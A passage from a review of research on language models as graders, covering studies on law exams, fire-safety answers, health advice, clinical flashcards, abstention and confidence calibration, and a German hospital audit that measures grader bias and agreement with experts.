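A grader might also be lenient by compressing the scale, so that its marks rise and fall with the experts' marks but by smaller amounts. A straight line fitted to the three totals has a slope of 0.13, so each extra point from the examiners corresponded to about an eighth of a point from GPT-4o. Rescaling the marks to correct for this would also magnify the errors, and the two-point advantage that GPT-4o gave Claude would become 15 points.

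Many grading studies report correlation, which hides both problems. For these three totals it is 0.80, which would look respectable even though the grader passed three texts that the examiners had failed. Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers, that the correlation can be 1 even if every grade is three points too high. Such an error doesn't affect a ranking, but it can change who passes.

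The most striking marks in the table, 28 against 0 for legal provisions, cannot settle the question. The examiners gave all three texts the same mark, so a constant shift of 28 points would account for the whole difference. The marks for construction are more informative. The examiners gave 18, 10 and 1, and GPT-4o gave 15, 18 and 15. GPT-4o was 14 points more generous than the examiners on the worst text but three points harsher on the best, which leniency cannot explain. A stretched scale cannot explain the marks either, because GPT-4o gave the best and worst texts the same 15 points. Construction is also largely a matter of form, where one would expect a language model to do well.

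GPT-4o was therefore too generous and bad at telling these texts apart. With the official pass mark of 50, its true-negative rate was zero, so its J could not be above zero however many good judgments it passed. A higher pass mark might have worked better, but we can't tell because GPT-4o did not mark any judgments by human candidates. A pass mark of 95 would have separated successful candidates from the models if GPT-4o had given those candidates 98, but no pass mark would have done so if it had given them 88. The lack of this comparison is probably the most serious gap in the study, more serious than the small number of texts.

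The comparison covers only three texts, one case and one model grader, released in 2024. The examiners knew that models had written the texts, because legal rules prevented a blind test. They maintained that knowing this made no difference, because the texts were so far below human work.

Their reported comments also conflict on how many members the appeal panel should have had. They faulted Claude for naming one member instead of three, but faulted GPT-4.1 for naming several instead of one. Elsewhere, Karp and colleagues write that the case called for one member and that all three texts named three. The answer key also accepts a single member. This looks like a mistake in the write-up, but at least one of the reported reasons must be wrong.

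Human law examiners disagree a good deal with each other, which could explain some of the difference between the model's marks and the examiners'. Nagl cites an experiment in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 German exam scripts. The highest and lowest marks for a script were on average 6.47 points apart, or 36% of the 18-point scale. The smallest difference between GPT-4o and the Polish examiners was 51% of the scale. Another committee might well have given GPT-4.1 a few points for its legal provisions, but is very unlikely to have given it 28.

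### Why the answer key did not help

In the finance study, an expert's reference was enough for GPT-4o, which mostly had to check whether a response reached the same result. In the Polish exam, it had the correct analysis and still failed as a grader. A judgment can run to thousands of words (Claude's was over 3,500), and the grader has to find where the text deals with each point, decide whether the reasons support the conclusion, and determine how many marks to deduct for each mistake.

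In its comment on Bielik's legal provisions, GPT-4o noted that Bielik's answer relied on Article 107(3) when the one to consider was Article 107(2), the central issue of the case. GPT-4o called this "a minor discrepancy" and took off two points out of 30. The key had enabled GPT-4o to find the error, but GPT-4o underestimated its importance. The key gave no weights, and it listed the rule that decided the appeal as one of twelve items, alongside the rule that a deadline falling on a Saturday moves to Monday.

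A key also cannot list every mistake a candidate might make. One of the provisions the models invented, Article 514(4), does not appear in the key, so a grader can reject it only by knowing the statute or looking it up. GPT-4o was instructed to check whether the required provisions were "included", but a text can include them and still misuse others.

Some of the failure may be due to the prompt. As printed, it has no place for the case file, so GPT-4o had little chance of detecting that GPT-4.1 had addressed an imaginary problem. It also leaves out the rule about cardinal errors, though Nagl notes that nobody has tested whether such a rule would have caught them. The output format puts each mark before the list of faults, so GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers, produced each mark without first identifying any faults. A better prompt could well have produced lower marks, but it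 is less clear whether it would have improved the ranking.

### Short answers from a fire agency

GPT-4o graded legal answers much better when the correct answer was short. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions people had asked South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety regulations, with the agency's official replies. The replies are typically a few sentences long and cite the relevant rule. GPT-4o was given the question, the official reply and a model's answer, and returned 1 if the answer was correct and sufficiently complete, or 0 otherwise.

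To check the grader, two of the researchers rated answers that GPT-4o itself had written:

| | Raters: correct | Raters: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

GPT-4o agreed with the raters on 88.3% of the answers. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers, or about 3% of the incorrect ones. Its true-positive rate was 85% and its true-negative rate 97%, which gives a J of 0.82 and a kappa of about 0.74.

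One of the rejected answers was to a question about whether a battery storage system could share its water inlet with the sprinklers. The official reply, citing the standard for storage systems, was that the inlet had to be separate. The model relied on the sprinkler standard and answered that it could be shared. Like Bielik in the Polish case, it had applied the wrong provision, but this time the mistake led to a conclusion that contradicted the reference, so GPT-4o could reject it without knowing either standard.

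Unlike in Poland, the grader's errors mostly came from being too strict. It tended to reject answers that gave more detail than the official reply. When someone asked where on an open-air vehicle ramp fire detectors were unnecessary, the agency named one exemption that might apply and advised consulting the local fire station. The model being graded listed every exemption in the standard. The raters accepted its answer, but GPT-4o, the grader, rejected it. Treating one short reply as the complete answer makes a grader strict, which may be the better error in fire safety.

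The two raters were not lawyers. Chae and colleagues argue that they did not need to be, since they had the official reply and the relevant rules in front of them, and they agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.88). This supports the idea that the task was mainly matching, but it also means the 88.3% measures agreement with careful readers rather than with specialists. The two studies also differ in language, country and scale of marking, so the better result cannot be attributed to answer length alone. But both used the same grader and concern the application of written rules, so neither an older model nor the legal subject matter explains the difference.

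### Stronger graders on law exams

No later study in Nagl's review used a newer model to re-mark the Polish judgments. The closest substitute is *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4o and its successors on the same student scripts from two German law exams. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for marks on a scale that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Unlike correlation, this kappa falls when a grader is uniformly generous.

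The graders marked each script with a minimal prompt, and again with more detailed instructions and the instructor's sample solution:

| Grader | Public law: minimal prompt | Public law: sample solution | Criminal law: minimal prompt | Criminal law: sample solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
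| GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

GPT-4o was a poor grader here too, with or without the solution, so its failure on the Polish exam was not specific to Polish law or to that prompt. GPT-5 was far better, but the newer GPT-5.1, when given the solution, did worse than GPT-5 and worse than it had done without the solution. No model given only the solution matched the human assistants in public law, whose agreement with the instructor was 0.91. GPT-5 reached that level when it also had the instructor's points scheme, a remedy that a later section discusses.

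All the graders in the table did worse in criminal law. The criminal-law scripts averaged about 6,600 words, against 1,500 in public law, which fits the view that a long argument is harder to check against a solution. But there are other possible reasons. The criminal-law scripts were take-home work on a more open question, and nobody measured how far human markers agreed on them. There were also only 16 public-law scripts, all answering one question.

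Results elsewhere are just as uneven. According to Nagl, grades from GPT-5 with a bare prompt had correlations of 0.66 to 0.80 with professors' grades on four American law-school exams. On Swiss law exams, a model grader given the professor's reference answer passed a statistical test of whether it could replace one of three experts, although those experts agreed only moderately. On summaries of Swiss court decisions, the scores of a model grader given a reference had a correlation of 0.26 with experts' scores, no better than a metric that counts shared words.

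Students wrote the German and American scripts, whereas the Polish grader was marking models' answers, and this difference may matter. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, had a grader compare each solution with a reference and apply ten general criteria. Its marks were on average within 0.01 points of the mean of three blind human reviewers, so it was not lenient on average. Yet its correlation with the reviewers on whether the result was legally correct fell from 0.76 for human-written solutions to 0.62 for model-written ones. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from 2026, also passed a test of whether it could stand in for a single expert on the human-written solutions but failed it on the model-written ones. Part of the fall in correlation could be because model-written solutions vary less in quality, which lowers a correlation even if the grader is equally careful. A fall would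 also be expected if fluent legal prose makes errors harder to notice.

The strongest model graders tested so far marked essays for the Thai bar exam. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave the same 15 answers, with the official reference answer and marking regulation, to three trained examiners and 26 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. The examiners and the models gave similar marks on ten of the answers. This is a much better result than the Polish one, on a similar but shorter task.

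The examiners disagreed over three answers to a question about a company director's authority. The answers reached the right conclusion but did not name Section 1023/1, the exception for people acting in good faith, on which that conclusion depended. The regulation does not say how to mark this omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. The average marks from 22 of the 26 models were in or near the 6 to 8 range, and no model consistently gave 1 or 2.

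Neither reading is a mistake, so choosing one over the other does not show incompetence. But the Polish examiners, who gave no text any points for its legal provisions, seem closer to the strict reading. A current frontier grader would probably catch more of the errors that GPT-4o missed, but it might still give much higher marks than such a committee unless someone told it how many points to deduct for a missing or misapplied provision. A more capable model would not have solved this in the Thai study, where Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that models that wrote better exam answers did not mark more like the strict examiner.

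## Health advice and clinical questions: agreement with specialists, and abstention

Health advice seldom has an official marking scheme, so researchers usually test a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of specialists. An early example, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found that dietitians and clinical psychologists agreed with GPT-4 less often than with each other. In a later study of short clinical answers, one grader from 2026 came close to an individual physician's level of agreement. But the best graders in that later study never abstained, even on questions where physicians often did.

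### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

Szymanski and colleagues wrote 25 questions each for dietetics and clinical psychology, on subjects such as food allergies, managing a disease through diet, anxiety and bipolar disorder. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every question. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then compared pairs of answers in their own field, and GPT-4 compared pairs in both. For each pair, they chose the better answer overall and answered two narrower questions, such as which answer was more accurate. GPT-4 had no reference answers. In a second run, the researchers prompted it to act as an expert in the field.

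The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the specialists.

| Which answer is better on | Dietetics: ordinary prompt | Dietetics: expert persona | Mental health: ordinary prompt | Mental health: expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
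| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

The paper's abstract gives the persona figures, 68% and 64%, as its main result, but the persona may have had very little effect. All the overall figures are multiples of 4%, as they would be if the study had merged the specialists' choices into one verdict for each of the 25 questions. In that case, the persona raised agreement by only one question in each field. The narrower categories had about ten questions each, so even the fall in clarity from 70% to 40% reflects a change on only three questions.

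Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better on accuracy in mental health than in dietetics because mental health has well-structured public resources, while dietetics is full of fads and conflicting advice. This fits the earlier argument about public text, but a difference of about three questions is weak support for it.

Raw percentages also overstate how well a grader agrees with specialists when it chooses between two answers, because random choices would match theirs half the time. If the grader and the specialists had each chosen both models equally often, 64% agreement would give a kappa of 0.28, and 60% would give 0.20. If both had preferred GPT-4o 70% of the time, chance agreement would be 58%, and 64% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.14. The study reports no correction for chance.

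The paper reports that dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and psychologists 72%. GPT-4 was 36 and 40 points short of perfect agreement, but only 11 and 12 points short of these more realistic standards. Even this comparison may make GPT-4 look better than it is. A specialist normally agrees with the majority of her colleagues more often than with any one of them, so if GPT-4's figures come from merged verdicts, the comparable human rates would be higher than 75% and 72%.

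The specialists' written reasons are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates and risk, and another wanted a stronger warning about the ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it told the person what they probably had based on a couple of nonspecific symptoms. GPT-4 often missed problems like these, and the reasons it gave mostly repeated details from the question or the answer.

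GPT-4 also tended to judge more detailed answers to be clearer. The specialists often preferred short answers, and one psychologist noted that a long list of symptoms might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. So the disagreements came from both missing knowledge and something like a length bias, and the study does not report how much each contributed.

Szymanski and colleagues then asked ten lay people for each field the overall question. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, and the expert persona lowered this to 76%. The researchers suspect that developers tune models mostly on the preferences of lay raters. A simpler explanation is that neither GPT-4 nor the lay raters recognised the errors, so both chose based on style and completeness.

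GPT-4 is long out of date, but a grader's agreement with specialists still seems to depend heavily on what it assesses. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, describes a recent comparison of five graders with clinicians. Even the best grader reproduced the human ratings on only some of the eleven criteria.

### Short clinical answers in German

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) gave graders a narrower task with a firmer standard. They took their questions from Ankizin, a collection of digital flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Each card is a sentence with one gap. Five models, from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, filled the gaps, and the researchers selected 3,800 questions with 19,000 answers. For four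 fifths of these questions, no model's answer matched the card's word for word, so simple text matching could not show whether the answers were correct.

Ten physicians labelled the answers "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", using "abstain" when they lacked the expertise to judge with confidence. All ten rated a core set of 200 questions. Two physicians rated each remaining question, and a tenth physician also rated it if the two had not reached a majority verdict on every answer.

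The physicians had the card's answer for guidance. One example in their instructions asks which vitamin is important for blood clotting, and the card's answer is vitamin K. "Phylloquinone" is correct because it is a chemical name for vitamin K, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too general. Even with the card's answer, a rater needs some medical knowledge to accept "phylloquinone", though much less than she would need without the card's answer.

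Nine models, mostly small or inexpensive, graded the same answers in February and March 2026, with the same criteria and the card's answer in the prompt. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the physicians' majority on the core questions, and how often it abstained across all 3,800.

| Rater | Cohen's kappa | Abstained: easiest questions | Abstained: hardest questions |
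|---|---|---|---|
| Individual physician | 0.71 | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.62 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.56 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.54 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.44 | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 | 5.3% | 7.5% |

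To get the physicians' kappa in the first row, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician's labels with the majority label of the other nine, which gave an average of 0.71. Agreement between two individual physicians was lower, at 0.61. Comparing Gemini 3 Flash with that lower figure would have made the grader look better than a physician simply because a majority is easier to agree with than one person.

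Gemini 3 Flash was therefore about as close to the majority as a typical member of the panel. This is a good result, but nobody tested the graders without the card's answer. The prompt included an instruction not to use that answer as a grading key, but the instruction would be unlikely to stop a model from relying on it. As with the fire agency's short replies, much of the grading may have consisted of matching responses to the reference answer, so the result is weak evidence of how Gemini 3 Flash would grade advice that has no reference.

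The study also looked for self-preference in the five graders that had written some of the answers. The researchers compared each grader's verdicts on its own answers with the average verdict of graders from other model families on the same answers. Four of the five were more favourable to their own answers, by 8 to 16 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B was 4 points harsher. Graders also favoured answers by another model in their own family in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points.

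An excess of this size could change a ranking, since the two best candidates were only 9 points apart by the physicians' count. But the comparison does not separate self-preference from general leniency. A grader whose acceptance rate was 10 points above the physicians' for every model would also appear to favour its own answers by 10 points. Subtracting the grader's excess on unrelated models' answers would correct for this. Some of the remaining excess could come from the grader repeating a mistake it made as a candidate, as seemed to happen in the finance study.

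### Graders that almost never abstain

As questions got harder, the median physician's abstention rate rose from 2.7% to 13.7% of answers. Gemini 3 Flash gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. On the core questions, it disagreed with the physicians' majority about 12% of the time. If that rate held throughout, the majority would have disputed roughly 2,300 of its verdicts. Individual physicians disagreed with the majority almost as often, but their rate counts only the answers they felt able to judge.

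The two weakest graders abstained most, as they should, but Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less on the hardest questions than on the easiest. Abstaining did not make either grader reliable. Their kappas are still the lowest in the table, even though those figures exclude the answers they abstained on.

The prompt may explain part of this. It told each model that it was medically knowledgeable and should abstain only if it lacked medical expertise, so a model that accepted the first statement had little reason to abstain. The physicians had more reason to, because most of them worked in neurology departments and the questions covered medicine in general. Philipp and colleagues also point out that counting abstentions does not show whether the graders would have abstained on the right cases.

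A little evidence on abstention comes from models answering medical questions instead of grading them. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), human annotators judged that a clinician would have abstained on 38 of 49 altered questions. The models abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11.

### What a grader gains by referring cases

Abstention can make a weak grader useful if the grader abstains on the cases it would probably get wrong. A physician can then review those cases and leave the rest to the grader. Otherwise, the physician has to check every verdict to find the errors, because they look the same as the correct verdicts.

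Suppose two graders each judge 1,000 answers and get 800 right. The first is more confident when it is more likely to be right. When its verdicts are sorted by confidence into five groups of 200, its accuracy is 98%, 94%, 86%, 70% and 52%. The second grader's confidence has no relation to its accuracy, which is 80% in every group. Each refers its least confident cases:

| Cases referred | First grader: accuracy on accepted cases | First grader: errors accepted | Second grader: accuracy on accepted cases | Second grader: errors accepted |
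|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 200 | 80% | 200 |
| 20% | 87% | 104 | 80% | 160 |
| 40% | 93% | 44 | 80% | 120 |
| 60% | 96% | 16 | 80% | 80 |
| 80% | 98% | 4 | 80% | 40 |

A physician who reads 400 answers can correct 156 of the first grader's errors but only 80 of the second's. The first grader can also leave fewer errors than a more accurate grader that never abstains. It leaves 104 after referring a fifth of its cases, while a grader that is right 88% of the time and refers nothing leaves 120. Each additional 200 cases referred to the physician removes fewer errors. Going from 20% to 40% referred removes 60, while going from 60% to 80% removes 12.

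Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, measured this trade-off on general factual questions. Their system reads the probabilities that the grader assigns to "true" and "false" as its verdict, and treats the grader as uncertain when they are nearly equal. If the grader is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it abstains. The researchers choose the cut-offs on cases with known verdicts, so that the error rate on accepted cases stays below a chosen cap with 95% confidence. These are the results for Qwen3-14B grading answers by a smaller Qwen model:

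| Error rate allowed | Accepted on TriviaQA (easier) | Accepted on HotpotQA (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% |

A hospital that could tolerate one error in twenty would have to review nearly all of the harder cases itself. Without web search, even with a 20% error cap, Qwen3-14B could accept only 35% of the HotpotQA cases, and the smallest grader could accept almost none. The method's error guarantee still holds with a weak grader, but only because it refers almost every case for review.

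These are small open models, and a current frontier grader would presumably accept far more. Another model decided which verdicts were right by comparing the answers with references. Badshah and colleagues used 1,000 known verdicts for each set of cut-offs, and in a medical version physicians would have to supply them.

Another system estimates the risk of error without labels, using a panel's uncertainty, the disagreement among its members and how much their verdicts shift when the prompt changes. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, used it to select the half of each dataset with the lowest estimated risk. On MMLU questions, the panel's majority was wrong 23% of the time overall and 6% of the time in that half. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, the error rate fell only from 34% to 20%. Several graders can confidently make the same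 mistake, in which case neither their confidence nor their agreement reveals it.

### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities behind a verdict, so users ask the grader how confident it is. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 graders on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult answer pairs in which one answer is right and the other subtly wrong. It measured the average gap between a grader's stated confidence and its accuracy at that level of confidence.

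| Grader | Accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 points |
| o3-mini | 74% | 16 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 points |

Most of the graders were overconfident, and the less accurate ones were usually more overconfident. GPT-4o mostly reported 90% to 100% confidence in verdicts that were right half the time. This is especially bad in a specialist field, because the graders whose cases most need to be referred are the least likely to report low confidence.

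An overconfident grader can still be useful if it is less confident when it is wrong. A grader that states 97% confidence on its correct verdicts and 91% on its mistakes is badly calibrated, but a cut-off at 95% would separate the two. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) provides some evidence for this from models answering questions. The median model stated a confidence of 90 or more on over 90% of items, so a cut-off at 50 flagged almost nothing. With a cut-off between 90 and 95, stated confidence became a usable signal for 28 or 29 of 33 models on one of the test sets.

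The answer format also affects how often a model expresses uncertainty. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it could answer in words, 27% when it had an option to abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. Asking a grader for a score from 1 to 5 may therefore be a poor way to find doubtful cases.

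Newer models have improved, though not steadily. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that two frontier models gave better confidence estimates than its human tester on multiple-choice questions, but that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. These findings again concern answering questions rather than grading answers. For grading, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that specialised models, which return a probability with each verdict, made more errors when that probability was close to one half.

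Developers can correct a grader's overconfidence by comparing its stated confidence with its results on labelled cases and rescaling that confidence. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether such a correction carries over to another domain. They used 12 small open models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as graders, across eight domains including school maths, coding and general knowledge. A standard correction fitted in one domain did harm in 34% of transfers to another, compared with 9% for a simpler correction fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new domain.

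Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibrated confidence in a new domain from unlabelled cases alone. A hospital therefore can't rely on a correction that someone else fitted on general questions, and needs at least a few verdicts from its own physicians. Even then, the correction only rescales the grader's confidence and leaves the order of the cases unchanged. The hospital can use it to estimate how many errors to expect above a cut-off, but if the grader's confidence is as high for its mistakes as for its correct verdicts, the hospital won't know which cases to refer.

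## German hospital documents: bias and competence measured together

Most studies of model graders measure either bias or agreement with experts. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) measured both, using the same graders on documents from a German hospital. One grader was right only about half the time, yet it seemed to pass on order bias because it was about equally accurate whichever of two texts came first.

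### The documents, the experts and the graders

The documents came from University Hospital Essen, where clinicians had already rated them for earlier studies.

| Documents | What the experts did | Experts per text | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Scored seven criteria from 1 to 5 | 3 or 4 | 105 summaries |
| Summaries of nursing records | Scored eight criteria from 1 to 5 and looked for stigmatising language | At least 4 | 97 summaries |
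| Discharge summaries | Chose between a human-written and a model-written summary on five criteria | 4 | 35 pairs |
| Letters telling cancer patients what a specialist board found and recommended | Marked clinical errors and their severity | 2 | 710 segments |

Qwen3-235B Instruct, a model from Alibaba, wrote the model-written summaries, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote the letters.

The six graders were open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. German hospitals could use such models most easily because European data-protection law restricts sending patient records to an outside company's servers. The graders were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, two versions of Qwen3-235B (Instruct, which answers directly, and Thinking, which reasons first), the smaller Qwen3-Next-80B, Mistral's Magistral Small, and MedGemma 27B, which Google trained further on medical text.

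Each grader was run with three prompts. The plain prompt listed the criteria as the experts had seen them, a second added written rules from the codebook used to train the experts, and a third added examples of judgments. A fourth set-up combined the votes of three of the graders, each using the plain prompt, but voting brought no clear gain.

### What replacing the experts would change

Agreement statistics don't tell a hospital which of its decisions would come out differently. Pakull and colleagues therefore ran a decision-impact analysis, which compares each of the experts' verdicts with the one a grader would have put in its place. For each task they used a grader and prompt that had agreed well with the experts:

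| Task | Grader and prompt | Effect of replacing the experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | gpt-oss-120b with examples | 57.2% of rating categories change | 48.5–64.8% |
| Choosing between two summaries | gpt-oss-120b with examples | 41.7% of winners change | 26.9–58.4% |
| Finding errors | Qwen3-235B Instruct with rules | 10% of major or critical errors go unnoticed | 5–18% |

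These figures may slightly overstate the graders' performance, because the researchers chose the graders by their results on the same data. The intervals are wide because the samples are small, especially the set of 35 pairs of discharge summaries.

The 57.2% counts any change of category, so a one-point difference counts as much as a four-point one. But the changes mostly went in one direction for each criterion, so they would not average out. This is how far gpt-oss-120b's scores were from the experts' on average, in points on the five-point scale:

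| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Organised | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The grader also rated the report summaries 1.31 points too high for succinctness. Subtracting these shifts would be risky. For usefulness, a correction fitted on the report summaries would make the nursing scores worse. The inflated accuracy scores are the most worrying for patients, but it's impossible to tell from an average whether the grader was lenient or missed mistakes.

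Pakull and colleagues report Gwet's AC2, a common agreement statistic that hides much of this. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance, but it is less sensitive to one category being very common. They weighted disagreements by the square of their size, so two scores one point apart on a five-point scale get 1 − (1/4)² = 94% of the credit for a perfect match. A grader can therefore score nearly every text a point too high and still have a high coefficient. Across all criteria, the graders had coefficients between 0.62 and 0.87 on the report summaries. Yet their mean absolute error, the average distance from the experts' median score, was significantly worse than the human benchmark of 0.53 in every set-up. On the nursing summaries, where the human benchmark was a looser 0.82, most graders were statistically indistinguishable from it.

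### Catching errors and raising false alarms

Of the three results, the highest recall was 0.90, for Qwen3-235B Instruct with rules, which missed only 10% of serious errors. Recall is the share of faulty segments that a grader flags. It is the same as the true-negative rate described earlier, since flagging a segment means rejecting it. But this grader also agreed least with the oncologists, with a Gwet coefficient of 0.517, which Pakull and colleagues attribute to many false alarms.

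Two of the reported figures allow a rough estimate of the number of false alarms. The confidence interval for the recall is 0.82 to 0.95, about as wide as expected if 80 of the 710 segments contained a serious error. With 80 faulty segments, a coefficient of 0.517 implies about 200 false alarms, or a third of the sound segments. The share stays close to a third even if there are 60 or 100 faulty segments. The grader's J would then be about 0.90 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.57.

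A grader like this could still save work. An oncologist who read only the flagged segments would read about 280 of the 710 and find about 72 of the 80 serious errors. Some of the false alarms may be real but minor errors, since the reference included only major and critical ones. Pakull and colleagues also think graders could sort texts for expert review, but should not approve them unsupervised.

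The other graders missed far more. With the same rules, a smaller share of Qwen3-235B Thinking's flags were false alarms, but its recall was only 0.62. MedGemma with rules had a recall of 0.13, so it missed about seven in eight serious errors. Its medical training did not make it a competent checker of these letters. This is weak evidence about medical training in general, because MedGemma is also one of the smaller models and the only one with such training.

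Agreement statistics would not have revealed this weakness either. The median Gwet coefficient for this task was about 0.84, and a grader that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.87 if 80 segments were faulty.

### Choosing the better discharge summary

To test for order bias, Pakull and colleagues showed each pair of discharge summaries twice, once with the human-written one first and once with it second. The graders reversed their choice on 17% to 34% of the comparisons. All were less accurate when the human-written summary came second:

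| Grader | Accuracy, human-written first | Accuracy, human-written second |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 54% | 30% |
| Magistral Small | 52% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50% | 48% |

MedGemma has an obvious order bias. Order also affected gpt-oss-120b, although its accuracy barely changed. Every grader reversed at least 17% of its choices when the order was swapped, so gpt-oss-120b must have gained nearly as many correct choices as it lost.

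The more serious problem with gpt-oss-120b is that both its figures are far below the human benchmark of 91%. A reversed choice is right in at most one of the two orders, so it already counts as up to half a correct answer in the average accuracy of 49%. Even if gpt-oss-120b had reversed 34% of its choices, the highest rate of any grader, and a perfect correction had settled all of them correctly, its accuracy would have risen by at most 17 points, to 66%. It makes the remaining mistakes in both orders, so shuffling the summaries cannot fix them.

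Adding examples to the prompt raised its accuracy by 14 points, and this is the version used in the decision-impact analysis. Its choices there were as follows:

| Preferred summary | Experts | gpt-oss-120b with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 84.6% | 66.3% |
| Model-written | 7.4% | 33.7% |
| Neither | 8.0% | 0% |

The grader matched the experts on 58.3% of comparisons. If it had picked at random in the proportions shown, it would have matched them on about 0.846 × 0.663 + 0.074 × 0.337 = 58.6%. Cohen's kappa calculated from these figures is therefore about zero, while Gwet's coefficient would be about 0.48. Kappa is a harsh measure when one answer is so common, but always choosing the human-written summary would have matched the experts 84.6% of the time.

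These calculations pool all five criteria, so they could hide some skill on one of them. The winner changed in 23% of pairs when the question was which summary seemed human-written, and in 54% when it was which was more clinically useful. Clinical usefulness depends much more on medical judgment, but the experts also agreed less with each other about it, so not all of the 54% is due to the grader.

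### Is there a preference for model-written text?

Pakull and colleagues also conclude that every grader favoured model-written text. When they swapped the order of the two summaries, MedGemma's choice moved towards the model-written one in 32% of comparisons and towards the human-written one in 2%. The imbalance was also statistically significant for gpt-oss-120b, whose odds of moving towards the model-written summary were 2.6 times its odds of moving the other way.

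This test may be measuring order bias a second time. A grader that changes its choice after the summaries are swapped has picked the same position twice. If the human-written summary came first before the swap, every change towards the model-written summary means the grader picked the first summary both times. A grader that chose by position alone would produce this imbalance. Accuracy also fell when the human-written summary came second, which fits this explanation.

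The overall shares of votes are better evidence. With examples, gpt-oss-120b chose the model-written summary in 33.7% of comparisons, while the experts chose it in only 7.4%, a difference too large for their ties to explain. But random choice would have picked it half the time. A grader that can't identify why clinicians prefer the human-written summary will choose the model-written one too often, even if it isn't biased toward a model's style.

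To separate the two explanations, a test would have to change the style of the summaries but not their quality, for example by rewriting the human summaries in a model's phrasing without altering their content. Pakull and colleagues suspect that the graders reward surface features typical of model output. They make a good case against simple self-preference, because Qwen3-235B Instruct wrote the model summaries, yet other graders moved towards those summaries more often than it did.

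### Do graders do worst where experts agree?

The audit also claims that graders diverge most from the experts on texts where the experts are unanimous, but whether this holds depends on the measure used. It would be alarming if true, since these texts should be the clearest cases.

Pakull and colleagues compared the spread of the graders' scores with the spread of the experts' scores, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M, it is

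JSD = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. In bits, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

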